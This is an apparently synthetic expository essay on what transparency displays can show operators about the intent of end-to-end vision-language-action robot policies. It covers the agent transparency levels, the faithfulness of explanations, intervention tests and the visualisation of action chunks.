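# What a transparency display can show of the intent of an end-to-end learned robot policy

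## Transparency displays, modular planners and end-to-end policies

A transparency display is a screen or overlay that shows a human operator what an automated system is doing, why, and what is likely to happen next. Engineers build such displays for drones, ground robots, aircraft automation and robot arms. The operator usually supervises the machine without steering every movement, and has to keep deciding whether to let it continue. Conventional robot software makes the display's content easy to produce, because it records a goal, the obstacles and a path before the robot moves, and a programmer can draw these on the screen. A robot's policy is the function that maps what it senses, and its instruction, to its next actions. In a growing number of robots, the policy is a single neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Such an end-to-end policy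 need not contain a goal, an obstacle record or a path in any form that a programmer could display.

Suppose an operator in an office is watching the camera feed of a robot arm in a distant storeroom. The arm's instruction is "put the soup can in the basket". Next to the can is a carton of soup, about as tall and with the same red label. If the arm reaches for the carton, the operator can stop it or take over with a joystick. But the two objects are a hand's width apart, and for most of the reach the video looks the same whichever one the gripper will close on. A useful display would show which object the arm is going to grasp while the operator still has time to intervene.

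### What the operator needs to see

The usual vocabulary for this comes from the US Army Research Laboratory, where Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) set out three levels of information that an interface can give about an agent in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. An agent here is any machine or program that pursues goals with some independence. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goal and the actions it proposes. In the storeroom, that could be a box around the can and a line from the gripper to it. Level 2 adds the reasoning behind the actions and the constraints on them, such as that the arm comes in from the left because the carton blocks the right. Level 3 adds the predicted outcome, the chance of success or failure, and the uncertainty in those estimates. An overlay might give the grasp a 90% chance of success and mark the risk of tipping the carton.

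The levels follow the engineer Mica Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a scene, understands what they mean together, and projects what comes next. A person's awareness builds up stage by stage, but Chen and colleagues departed from Endsley by allowing an interface to skip a level. An operator under time pressure may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. The storeroom operator, with a second left before contact, has little use for an explanation of the approach angle.

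Chen and colleagues wanted transparency displays to give operators trust that fits the machine's actual reliability, not simply more trust. An operator who trusts the machine too much accepts wrong actions, and one who trusts it too little overrides right ones. A good display should reduce both errors, so it should lower trust in a machine that often fails. A display that does not match what the machine is doing gives the operator more reason to accept a wrong action than a bare video feed would, for example when the screen shows a line to the can while the arm is moving toward the carton.

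Experiments partly support the model. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews three research programmes that used it. In one, participants watched for threats while monitoring a simulated robot mule that carried an infantry squad's supplies. They understood its reasons and predicted its next state better when the display showed all three levels rather than two, and their workload did not rise measurably. Marking uncertainty as well brought no further gain. In another, participants reviewed plans that a software agent proposed for a group of unmanned vehicles. They accepted good plans and rejected bad ones most reliably when they saw all three levels. A repeat of the study found the same benefit, but slower responses.

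In the rest of the programme, adding detail did not always help. A software agent recommended route changes to people guiding a robot convoy. When it gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, participants followed it less blindly and chose better routes. When the message also gave the age of the information, the benefit disappeared. In a second experiment, where participants had information on both routes, reasons appeared to hurt participants who had described themselves as prone to complacency. Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies from the wider literature in a meta-analysis and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

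The agents in the three programmes ran in simulation, where experimenters can set both the agent's behaviour and the on-screen account of it. The studies therefore measure how a correct display affects people, but they do not establish how to produce one.

### What a modular robot can put on the screen

In conventional robots, the information on a transparency display comes from the software itself. This software is a modular stack, split into perception, prediction, planning and control, with readable data passed between the parts. Perception turns the camera image into a list of objects, such as soup cans and cartons, each with a label, a position and usually a confidence score. Prediction estimates where moving things will be over the next few seconds. A storeroom arm hardly needs it, but in a self-driving car this module outputs one or more likely paths for every nearby vehicle and pedestrian.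 Planning searches for paths to the goal, rejects those that collide with something, and typically scores the rest by adding up penalties for such things as length, duration and closeness to obstacles. Control then turns the chosen path into motor commands and corrects deviations.

For robot arms, the open-source planning program MoveIt makes these objects easy to inspect. MoveIt's *The move_group* describes the program's planning scene, a stored representation of the world and the robot's current state. In the tutorial *Move Group C++ Interface*, the programmer sets a target pose for the gripper and requests a plan, and the program draws the resulting trajectory as a line in a 3D viewer. The programmer then adds a box measuring 10 centimetres by 1.5 metres by 50 centimetres to the scene and requests another plan, and the new line goes around the box. A constraint can also require the gripper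 to stay level, as it would need to when carrying an open can.

Each stored object supports one level of the transparency model. The target, the labelled objects and the path show what the robot is doing (level 1). The obstacles, the constraints and the cost explain why it takes this path and not a shorter one (level 2). The end of the path, the forecast motion of other things and the remaining clearance show what should happen next (level 3). If the planner finds no path, the program reports the failure before the arm moves.

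The drawn line is trustworthy because the controller receives the same path. In an NVIDIA tutorial for its robot simulator, the user clicks Plan to display the hand's planned movement, then Execute to make the hand move as planned. SlicerROS2's *Motion Control*, the manual for a link between robots and a medical imaging program, describes the same arrangement, in which a script can draw the planned trajectory as a line and Execute sends that trajectory to the robot's controller. Low-level controllers then "turn the trajectory into actual movements", according to nu-msr's course notes, *MoveIt 2 Introduction*.

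The robot's motion does not match the displayed plan exactly. A controller tracks a path only within some tolerance, and MoveIt's documentation warns that the tolerances a programmer sets in its planning interface apply to planning, not to execution. The interface also has a single command that makes a new plan and executes it immediately. If a programmer displays one plan and then calls that command, the robot may follow a different path from the one displayed. But the size and source of these mismatches are known, and a careful programmer can avoid the worst of them.

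Perception errors are more common, and the shared record helps the operator catch them. Suppose the detector in the storeroom mistakes the carton for the can. The stack will plan a path to the carton, and the display will show that path and a box marked "soup can" around the carton. The label is wrong, but the display correctly shows where the robot plans to go. The operator can see that the object is a carton, and so has the evidence needed to press stop.

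*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) used a physical arm to test how useful this kind of display is in shared autonomy. In shared autonomy, a person steers with a joystick while the software infers the person's goal and helps. The software keeps a confidence score for each candidate object, picks the most likely one, and computes a movement *u*ᵣ towards it. The arm carries out the blend *u* = (1 − α)*u*ₕ + α*u*ᵣ, where *u*ₕ is the joystick command and α rises with confidence. The screen showed the same inferred goal that was used to compute *u*ᵣ, so it always matched the assistance. It showed only the software's inference about the person's goal, which is narrower than a plan of the robot's own.

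Twenty-five participants shelved groceries and sorted recycling with the same assistance but different feedback. All four kinds of feedback (visual or spoken, with the top guess alone or with confidence scores for several candidates) raised the share of time in which the software's guess matched the person's real goal and reduced the number of times the guess switched. The differences among the four were not significant. Trust rose significantly only with the single box around the top guess in the cluttered sorting task, from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale. Preferences varied with clutter, with 52% of participants liking the full set of scores best for shelving but only 16% for sorting, where 48% chose the single box. For an operator who faces a can and a carton, then, one box on the right object may provide most of the benefit. The result applies less well to pure supervision, since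 Belsare's participants had a hand on the joystick throughout and could easily correct a wrong guess.

### How a vision-language-action model produces a motion

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a language instruction and outputs robot actions. Most begin as a vision-language model, a network that has learned from web data to connect pictures with text. Engineers then train it further on recordings of robots, usually under human control. Physical Intelligence, a company that builds VLAs for arms and mobile robots, describes the standard recipe in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025), which breaks it into the following steps.

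The network first converts all its inputs into tokens, which it can process in a common format. It cuts each camera image into small patches and encodes each patch as a vector, a list of numbers. Each word or word fragment of the instruction becomes a vector of the same length, and the readings from the robot's joints are also encoded this way by some method. The model's backbone, a large transformer of the type behind current language models, then processes all the vectors together. In each of its layers, every token can draw in information from others, so after many layers the vectors for patches that show a red label may also carry information about the word "soup". The backbone outputs a large array of numbers, none of which is labelled "target", and no step in the calculation requires the network to choose an object before it computes a motion.

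The last step converts the array into an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the policy outputs at once. If each action has *d* numbers, such as joint angles, and the chunk runs for *H* steps, the model must produce *H* × *d* numbers. There are two main ways to produce them.

One way to generate motion is to treat it as text. Engineers divide the range of each number in an action into bins and give each bin its own token, and the model then writes action tokens one after another, as a language model writes words. *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* (Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) did this for an arm that pushes objects around a table, where an action is only a small shift in two directions. An arm with seven numbers per action and 50 steps per chunk would need 350 tokens per chunk. A method called FAST shortens the list by rewriting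 each joint's curve over time as a sum of slow and fast waves, rounding the result, and merging common combinations into single tokens. The model still has to produce the tokens in sequence, and Driess and colleagues put the usual control rate of such models below two cycles per second.

The other way adds an output network that produces the whole chunk at once by removing noise. In training by flow matching, the engineers take a recorded chunk *a* and random noise ω of the same shape, and mix them:

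*a*^τ = τ*a* + (1 − τ)ω, with τ between 0 and 1.

The output network receives the mixture and learns to predict ω − *a*, the difference between the noise and the real motion. At run time there is no recorded motion, so the robot starts from pure noise, subtracts a little of the predicted difference at a time, and ends with a clean chunk. Diffusion heads are closely related and also work from noise to motion. The output network, which Driess and colleagues call an action expert, is much smaller than the backbone, so it can run fast enough for delicate work such as folding laundry.

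In the storeroom, either method outputs a block of numbers that moves the gripper for perhaps the next second. These numbers can be read as motion, but they do not identify the object the gripper is moving toward.

### What is left to draw

A policy that maps images directly to commands does not need most of what the modular stack stored. Some VLAs still produce similar intermediate outputs, because these help training or performance, or because the designers wanted people to be able to read them.

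| Stored in a modular stack | In a VLA that outputs only actions | Possible extra output |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled objects and positions | Gone | A box or contact point on the object |
| Forecast motion of other things | Gone | A predicted image or video |
| Path to the goal | Only the next action chunk | A longer predicted path |
| Cost and constraints | Gone | Reasoning text |

*A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai and colleagues, 2025) sorts the outputs of VLAs into eight types: language descriptions, program code, affordances (where and how to touch an object), trajectories, goal states such as a picture of the finished task, latent representations that only the network can interpret, raw actions, and reasoning. Its definition of a VLA includes systems in which a language model writes a plan and a conventional controller carries it out, and these keep something close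 to the stored plan of a modular planner. Other VLAs output only raw actions. Zhong and colleagues expect near-term models to combine predicted video, trajectories and affordances, and later ones to go directly from a short verbal subtask to raw actions. If they are right, later models may no longer produce a predicted path or video to display, but a display could still show the subtask, such as "pick up the can".

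For a display, where an extra output occurs in the model's computation matters as much as its type. If one part of the model draws a path and another part, the controller, takes it as input, the display can at least show something the controller receives. But the controller is itself a learned network and is not guaranteed to follow the path as a conventional controller would.

Other extra outputs sit on a side branch, and no later step uses them. The training method of Driess and colleagues shows that such a branch can even predict actions. They train the backbone to predict action tokens while training a smaller action expert to produce continuous motion, and at run time the expert drives the robot. A display that decoded the backbone's tokens would usually show a plausible movement, since the tokens come from the same model, trained on the same demonstrations, but the motors would be following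 the expert's output.

Text that a model generates after an action cannot have influenced that action. Wulff and colleagues trained one model to produce both action tokens and a sentence describing the next step, and tried both orders. They report more accurate actions when the action tokens came first, but the gain was slight. The cosine similarity between predicted and recorded movements, where 1 means the same direction and 0 no relation, rose from 0.01 to 0.04, and the squared error did not change. They also scored each sentence against a human caption and each action against a recorded movement, but neither score compares the sentence with the model's own action. A model could score well on its sentences and still name the can as its target while moving the gripper to the carton. An account is faithful only if it reflects the process that produces the action, and good scores for sentences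 and actions cannot establish that.

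## What counts as the intent of a policy that stores no plan

A vision-language-action model may store neither a goal nor a path, so a designer has to define "intent" before anyone can check whether a display shows it accurately. An operator may want to know any of four facts about the robot, and what a display shows can relate to the robot's behaviour in three ways.

### Four things an operator may want to know

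An operator in the storeroom who asks what the arm intends may want to know its next motion, such as moving the gripper twelve centimetres forward and slightly to the left. They may want to know the target, or the current subgoal in a longer task, which here is to grasp the can. They may want to know the expected outcome, such as the can in the basket and the carton still upright. Or they may want to know the reason, such as the object's shape matching the word "can".

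A display can get one of these right and leave the operator ignorant of another. Research on how people read robot movement already separates the motion from the target. A motion is predictable, as Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, use the term, if it is what an observer who knows the goal would expect, typically the shortest path. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can quickly infer it from the movement. For a trajectory ξ and a goal *g*, predictability concerns P(ξ | *g*) and legibility concerns P(*g* | ξ). Shi and colleagues give the standard score for legibility as

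legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(*g*\* | ξ up to time *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* ÷ ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *g*\* is the true goal and the weight *f*(*t*) is larger early in the movement, when a correct guess is worth most.

A straight reach to the can is predictable, but when the carton is a hand's width away, it is hardly legible until the last moment. A path that swings wide of the carton at the start is longer but reveals the target sooner. In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) built a policy that takes this exaggerated path only when a wrong target lies close to the right one. So even a perfectly accurate drawing of the next half-second of motion may not show the operator which object the arm is going for. Chen and colleagues put the goal and the proposed action together on level 1 of their transparency model, which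 does no harm when one planner supplies both, but with a VLA the target needs separate evidence.

The outcome can differ from the target, since an arm can aim at the can and drop it. *LM-X* (2026), from the company Humanoid Robot (Shanghai) and a China Telecom business, describes a policy that outputs more than actions. It also estimates progress on the task, predicts the movements up to the task's next event, and measures how reliable the current command is.

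The reason behind an action matters most when the scene changes. Suppose the can stood on the left in every training demonstration, and the policy learned to reach left. While the can is on the left, a display that names it as the target is correct, but a display that gives the can's shape as the reason is wrong, even though the arm is doing the right thing. The operator discovers the error when someone swaps the can with the other object and the arm still reaches left.

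### Prediction, cause and commitment

What a display shows predicts the robot's behaviour if it usually matches what the robot then does. The text or path that the display copies causes the behaviour if it is also an input to the action, so that a different text or path would have produced a different motion. The robot is committed to what the display shows if it will keep pursuing it as circumstances change, within reasonable limits.

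Each relation needs its own experiment. To measure prediction, a researcher runs the robot many times and counts the matches. To establish cause, the researcher runs an intervention test, editing the content while keeping the camera images and the instruction the same. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports such a test on a simulated robot, where edits to the policy's reasoning text changed what the robot did. To test commitment, the researcher keeps the content the same and changes the scene, for example by moving the can a few centimetres or dimming the lights.

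The idea of commitment comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention is more than a strong desire. Someone who merely wants tea may want coffee a minute later. Someone who intends to make tea has settled the question and does not reopen it without some reason. The intention also leads them to think about means, such as where the kettle is, and to rule out options that would get in the way, such as giving a guest the last tea bag.

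We can apply this to a robot arm without supposing that it has a mind. For an operator's purposes, the arm is committed to the can if it still goes for the can after someone nudges the arm, tries another grasp when one slips, and does not switch to the carton because the carton is now slightly closer. An end-to-end policy may well behave this way, but its design does not guarantee it. Each time it replans, it computes a new action chunk from the instruction and fresh images, with no record of its earlier choice unless engineers feed one back. The instruction stays the same, but it does not settle which of the two objects the policy will treat as the soup can. If the policy is almost equally likely to choose either object, a shadow could switch the next chunk to the other one, as could the random noise from which a flow-matching policy starts. A display that was right a second ago would then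 be wrong, although nothing important in the storeroom had changed.

Modular robots seem open to the same complaint. A self-driving car's planner may compute a new path ten times a second, and an emergency braking system can overrule it at any moment, so the path on the passenger's screen also goes out of date almost at once. I think the complaint is fair for paths. A planner that starts afresh in every cycle, with no penalty for switching, can alternate rapidly between overtaking a parked van and waiting behind it, and neither option would be an intention in Bratman's sense.

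A modular stack normally keeps the goal in a separate record that survives replanning. When a box appears in the storeroom, the path changes but the target is still the can. The stack also records what happened, such as a new entry in the obstacle list or a stop issued by the safety system, and a programmer can put either on the screen. Bratman's account allows plans to change for a reason. Engineers could give a VLA something similar by adding a subgoal that stays fixed until a separate check marks it as done, though the learned controller would still have to follow it.

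### Faithful and plausible accounts

Whether an explanation of an action convinces people is separate from whether it reflects the process behind the action. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) makes this distinction for language-processing models, calling an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's output. The paper's example of plausibility without any guarantee of faithfulness is a text generator that learns from explanations written by people. Its training rewards sentences that resemble what a person would write, whether or not they reflect what the model computed.

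They think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads its explanation, and mistakes it for the model's real reasoning.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore rule out two common ways of measuring faithfulness. The first is to ask people how good an explanation is, because anyone who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The second is to compare explanations with human-written reference answers, because a faithful explanation of a mistaken action ought to look mistaken. Wulff and colleagues' sentence scores are of this second kind. They are rough even as a measure of plausibility, since a statement with "move" where the caption had "place" scores lower although the meaning is close.

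*Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), a thesis, reports a simulated driving study in which 232 participants rated a car's driving ability lower when its explanations contained errors, although the driving was identical. A fluent explanation probably also raises people's ratings of poor driving.

A policy's design doesn't settle the matter either, since Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that someone has to verify. *LM-X* presents its model's progress estimate and predicted next event as part of control because both feed into the network that generates the action. But that connection shows only that they could influence the action.

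Strict faithfulness is probably unattainable in any case. A readable explanation is much shorter than the computation it describes, so it loses information and will not match the computation on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, and for which kinds of input. No standard measure has emerged since. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

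### A causal chain from the image to the action

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, studied this question in driving models that write reasoning text before they act. They call the text functional if it improves the action, which it can do without being faithful. Learning to describe road scenes might improve a network's internal representation of them, and the part that steers could then use that representation and ignore the sentences. Text can also be faithful but harmful, as when an arm's text reads "grasp the nearest red object" and that sentence causes the arm to go to the carton.

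Foutter and colleagues also distinguish two standards of faithfulness. Mechanistic faithfulness requires that the decision depends on the text, which only an intervention can show. A researcher can assess behavioural faithfulness by reading the text and watching the action.

To define the mechanistic standard, they describe a chain. The policy receives an observation *o*, such as the camera images. It writes a description of the scene *z*₁, then a justification *z*₂, then a short driving decision *z*₃ such as "lane keeping" or "turn right", and it finally outputs an action *a*, a series of points for the car to drive through. In a faithful policy, each step depends only on the one before it:

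p(*a*, *z* | *o*) = p(*z*₁ | *o*) × p(*z*₂ | *z*₁) × p(*z*₃ | *z*₂) × p(*a* | *z*₃).

The images can then affect the action only through the words. The last step of an ordinary reasoning policy is p(*a* | *z*, *o*), so the part that produces the motion receives both the images and the text, and could work from the images alone.

The intervention is to overwrite one step by hand, which the formula marks with "do". If a researcher replaces the justification *z*₂ with another one, *z*₂′, a mechanistically faithful policy satisfies

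p(*a* | do(*z*₂ = *z*₂′), *o*, *z*₁) = E[p(*a* | *z*₃)],

where E is the average over the decisions *z*₃ that the policy would write after *z*₂′. In other words, the action must be whatever results from letting the chain run on from the altered step, and the same must hold for every other step. If the researcher changes "lane keeping" to "turn right", the car has to turn right, and the images must have no side route by which they could restore the original course.

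Taken literally, this formula sets a strict standard. The words "turn right" do not contain the position of the kerb, and an arm given only the sentence "grasp the can" would miss. A policy could meet the standard only if its text included something like coordinates. A looser version, in which the text determines the target and the images determine the details of the movement, would be enough for an operator.

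Intervening on every step is also impractical during training, so Foutter and colleagues use a weaker consistency check. They compare five pairs: the scene with its description, the description with the justification, the justification with the decision, the decision with the path, and the justification with the path. The trace scores 1 if all five pairs agree and 0 otherwise.

According to the proof, a mechanistically faithful policy always scores 1 on the consistency check, provided that the judge of agreement makes no errors and the words have the effect that their ordinary meaning suggests. Under these conditions, consistency is necessary for faithfulness, because each step of a faithful policy comes from the previous one. A car whose text reads "slow down" while its path speeds up must have got the path from something other than the text. The condition on meaning is needed because a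 policy that turned right whenever its text read "turn left" would pass the overwriting test, since the text controls the motion, but fail the consistency check every time.

Consistency between a policy's text and its actions does not prove that the text is faithful. Both may come from the same images, through a network that learned from demonstrations in which words and movements matched. They would then be expected to agree on familiar scenes even if the text had no influence on the motion, so even a thousand consistent traces would not show that it did. To test for that influence, a researcher has to alter the text and see whether the motion changes.

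### Two imagined robots

In the first imagined storeroom, a separate network receives the same camera images as the arm's policy and generates a sentence about what the arm will do next. Over a year of work, these sentences are never wrong. If someone unplugs the network, the arm moves exactly as before. The display is predictive and consistent, but it has no effect on the arm's actions and is not a faithful account of how the policy chose them.

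An operator who only decides whether to press stop loses little from the missing causal link. If the narrator's forecasts held in every possible scene, the link would matter only to someone who wanted to redirect the arm by editing the sentence. But a year's record covers only that year's scenes. Because the narrator and the policy are separate networks, the forecast may not match what the policy does in the first unfamiliar scene, and the screen would give no sign of it.

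In the other storeroom, the policy writes "grasp the can" and its controller uses that line, so changing it to "grasp the carton" sends the arm to the carton. But a camera mount has slipped by a few centimetres, and in one reach out of four the gripper closes on the wrong object. In those reaches the text is faithful and matches the policy's target, but it misleads the operator about the result. It would still help an engineer, because it shows that the fault comes after the choice of target. If the fault were instead in the learned controller, so that the command itself went to the carton, the text and the command would disagree in those reaches. The text would still influence the motion to some extent, which is one reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

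This clumsy arm may or may not be committed to its stated target. If it puts the carton down and goes back for the can, an operator can rely on that target over the next minute. If it drops the carton in the basket and stops, the target was reliable for only one reach. Which relation matters most depends on the operator's job. Someone with a finger on the stop button needs the stated target to predict the arm's motion. Someone who corrects the robot by rewriting its text needs that text to cause the motion. Anyone who plans to look away for a while, or to put a hand into the workspace, needs the arm to be committed to the target.

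### Accuracy when the robot is failing

Prediction is the easiest of the three relations to measure, but overall accuracy can be high even when the display is usually wrong in the cases that matter. In an invented example, researchers divide an arm's work into 1,000 short intervals. The arm goes for the can, as instructed, in 950 of them and for the carton in the other 50. The display shows the correct target in 98% of the normal intervals and 30% of the failures, so it is correct in 931 + 15 = 946 intervals, or 94.6%.

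| | Arm goes for the can | Arm goes for the carton | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display shows the can | 931 | 35 | 966 |
| Display shows the carton | 19 | 15 | 34 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The display is wrong in 35 of the 50 failures, although the figure sounds excellent. A fixed label reading "the robot will take the can" would be more accurate, since it would be right 95% of the time.

The table also gives the chance of failure after each reading. Before looking at the display, the operator should expect a failure in 5% of intervals. When the display shows the can, the chance falls only to 35 in 966, or 3.6%, so the operator learns almost nothing from that reading. When it shows the carton, the chance rises to 15 in 34, or 44%, which makes it a useful alarm. But an operator who stopped the arm at every carton reading would stop it needlessly 19 times and still miss 35 failures.

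Real displays may well have this profile. Recordings of successful work contain many normal intervals and few failures, so the simplest thing for a display trained on them to learn is that the robot does as instructed. Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to grade faithfulness separately for different regions of the input suits this problem. A study should report how often the display is right during failures and how often it raises a false alarm, alongside any overall figure.

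### Asking people to forecast the robot

Even a correct display helps only if people can use it. The direct test is whether a person can predict the robot's next action from the display. Jacovi and Goldberg credit the general idea to Doshi-Velez and Kim, who in 2017 proposed asking people to simulate a model's decision from only the input and the explanation. In the storeroom, participants would see the scene and the display and name the object the arm will grasp before its motion reveals the choice. Their answers would be scored against what the arm then did.

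They also need to make the forecast without the display, or the researchers cannot tell what the display added. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has a workable design, although it studies a language model answering yes-or-no questions rather than a robot. Participants guess the model's answer before seeing its explanation and again afterward. The instructions tell them to guess what the model will answer, even if they think that answer is wrong. The storeroom study would need the same instruction, because people will tend to forecast the can when the robot's command mentions one. The researchers would also have to include many failures, since a random sample of reaches would contain very few.

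A good score would show that the display is useful for prediction, but not that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fraudulent explanation system that highlights words in a text. The system highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users soon trust the model at the right times and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

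No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run this test on a vision-language-action model, showing people a display of its intent and scoring their forecasts of its next action, though several come close. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked 29 people to forecast the next move of a simulated rescue worker on a grid, first without an explanation and then with one. They produced the explanations by fitting a decision tree to the agent's observed behaviour and having a language model put the relevant branch into words. The odds of a correct forecast were about four times as high with these explanations as without them, and people did about as well as they did with a human expert's explanations.

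The same participants could not reliably tell which explanations contained invented facts. The odds were also 14 to 18 times as high as with two cruder kinds of explanation, which suggests that those were worse for people than no explanation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that explanations built this way are not guaranteed to match the agent's actual decision process, so their method closely resembles the imagined narrator. Their agents also operated in a far simpler environment than a storeroom, and hand-written rules produced the behaviour in their evaluation data.

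*CoRI* (2025) tested a way for a robot to tell people what it is about to do when it works in physical contact with them. Its 16 participants rated the statement "I felt confident predicting the robot's next action". Because this measures how sure they felt, a convincing but wrong display could score well.

The nearest test on learned policies for real arms is *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026). It used recordings from published evaluations of robot models, including OpenVLA. The 112 online participants read a task request, saw a still image of the robot, and received some combination of success rates and descriptions of likely failures. They then rated their confidence that the robot would succeed and watched the outcome on video. The researchers counted "agree" and "strongly agree" as forecasts of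 success. Of the four kinds of information, only an estimated success rate for the task itself significantly improved the forecasts, which were then correct 61.9% of the time.

That result is modest because the tasks had an average success rate of about 66%, and the researchers chose each video at random according to the real rate, so a person who forecast success every time would have been right about as often as the participants. Participants also forecast whether the robot would succeed, with no display of what it was about to do. An operator who learns that the arm succeeds four times out of five still does not know whether it is now reaching for the can or the carton.

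## The action chunk: the next second of commanded motion

A vision-language-action model has to output commands even if it stores no plan, so a display can draw the action chunk without retraining the policy or adding a second network. The drawing shows the commanded motion exactly but only a short time ahead, and the robot normally discards part of the chunk without executing it.

### Why policies output several actions at once

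A policy that imitates human demonstrations one action at a time tends to accumulate errors, because a slightly wrong movement puts the arm where no demonstration went, and the next prediction gets worse. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) addressed this with Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), a policy that controls a pair of cheap arms by predicting 100 actions at once. Each action sets 14 target positions, seven per arm, and the arms take 50 actions per second, so a chunk covers two seconds. In two simulated tasks, average success rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100. It fell slightly with chunks of 200 and 400, probably in part because the arms reacted too slowly to what the cameras showed.

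*Diffusion Policy* (2023) describes a policy that generates action chunks from noise and executes only the start of each one before computing the next from fresh images, which engineers call receding-horizon control. On real arms, it predicted 16 actions at ten per second and executed six or eight of them. Executing eight worked best on most tasks, because executing fewer made the motion less consistent and executing more delayed reactions. *Unpacking the Individual Components of Diffusion Policy* (2024) reports that executing several actions in a row improved performance by 10–20% on most tasks, though a hammering task went better with single actions. Removing receding-horizon control lowered performance by about 15% on long tasks and helped slightly on short ones.

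Current VLAs work the same way. π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, outputs 50 actions spaced 20 milliseconds apart. By default, the robot executes 25 of them and then pauses while the model computes the next chunk (Black, Galliker and Levine, *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, 2025). The policies in *Horizon-Coupled Obstacle Guidance for Relative-Action Diffusion Policies* (2026) also execute only the first part of each chunk.

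| Policy | Actions per chunk | Actions per second | Time covered | Executed before the next chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 100 | 50 | 2 s | 1, after averaging with older chunks |
| Diffusion Policy, real arms | 16 | 10 | 1.6 s | 6 or 8 |
| π0.5 | 50 | 50 | 1 s | 25 |

### From joint angles to a ghost arm

A list of joint angles means little to an operator. Forward kinematics turns it into positions, using only the angles and the known lengths of the arm's links. For a flat arm with two links of lengths *l*₁ and *l*₂, the gripper is at

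*x* = *l*₁ cos θ₁ + *l*₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂), *y* = *l*₁ sin θ₁ + *l*₂ sin(θ₁ + θ₂).

With links of 40 and 30 centimetres and both angles at 30°, the gripper is 49.6 centimetres out and 46.0 up. If the tenth action in the chunk commands 28° and 32°, the same formula gives a position 50.3 centimetres out and 44.8 up. A real arm has six or seven joints and moves in three dimensions, so the program multiplies one matrix per joint, but the calculation is still geometry and involves nothing learned.

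Repeating this for all 50 actions gives 50 gripper positions, which the display can join into a line, or 50 poses of the whole arm, which it can draw as a translucent "ghost" moving ahead of the real arm. To overlay either drawing on the camera image, the program also needs the camera's position and lens settings. If someone has knocked the camera out of place, the drawing will be displaced even though the command is correct.

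Some policies output gripper poses instead of joint angles. The line is then easy to draw, but the ghost arm is harder, because a seven-joint arm can hold its gripper in the same pose with its elbow in many different positions. Unless the display solves for the joints the same way the robot's controller does, the ghost's elbow may clear a shelf that the real elbow will hit. If the policy outputs relative actions, each a small shift, the program has to add them up, starting from the arm's measured pose.

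### How much of the line the robot executes

For π0.5, a chunk of 50 actions at 50 per second covers one second. If the robot replans after 25 actions, it executes only the first half-second of each chunk, and the second half of every line on the screen shows actions that it discards.

The operator's warning also shrinks between one chunk and the next. When a chunk arrives, the robot is committed to half a second of motion. Just before the next one arrives, it is committed to almost none, and it will discard nearly all of the line ahead of the gripper. The average warning is a quarter of a second, roughly the time a person takes to press a button when a light comes on, which leaves no time to judge whether the motion is wrong. An operator who wants to stop a bad reach has to rely on the discarded tail, which is a forecast of what the next chunk will command. A display should at least distinguish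 the two parts, for example with a solid line for the first half and a faint one for the tail.

ACT can compute a new chunk at every step. Up to 100 chunks then contain a prediction for the same instant, and the arms execute a weighted average of them in which the oldest prediction counts most. The display should draw this average, because the arms don't follow any single chunk exactly. Most of the average is determined early. For an instant half a second away, 75 of the eventual 100 predictions already exist, and they make up over three-quarters of the result because older predictions count more.

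Driving models are at the other extreme, usually outputting waypoints, points for the car to drive through, that reach several seconds ahead. At 50 km/h, a four-second path covers about 56 metres, enough to show a turn or a lane change. But a car that replans ten times a second follows only the first fortieth of each path, and the rest is a forecast. The forecast may still be fairly good, because a car can't jump sideways and the lanes restrict where it can go, while a gripper above a table can go almost anywhere. A waypoint is also a less direct command than a joint target, since a separate controller still has to work out the steering and braking.

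### An exact command with no goal in it

The executed part of the chunk is the most trustworthy thing a display can show about a learned policy, because it is the same array of numbers that goes to the robot's controller. If an engineer overwrote those numbers, the arm would move differently. Text, video and paths that the model generates as separate outputs need an intervention test to establish that they affect the arm's motion. The chunk will also remain available if later models output raw actions directly, as Zhong and colleagues expect.

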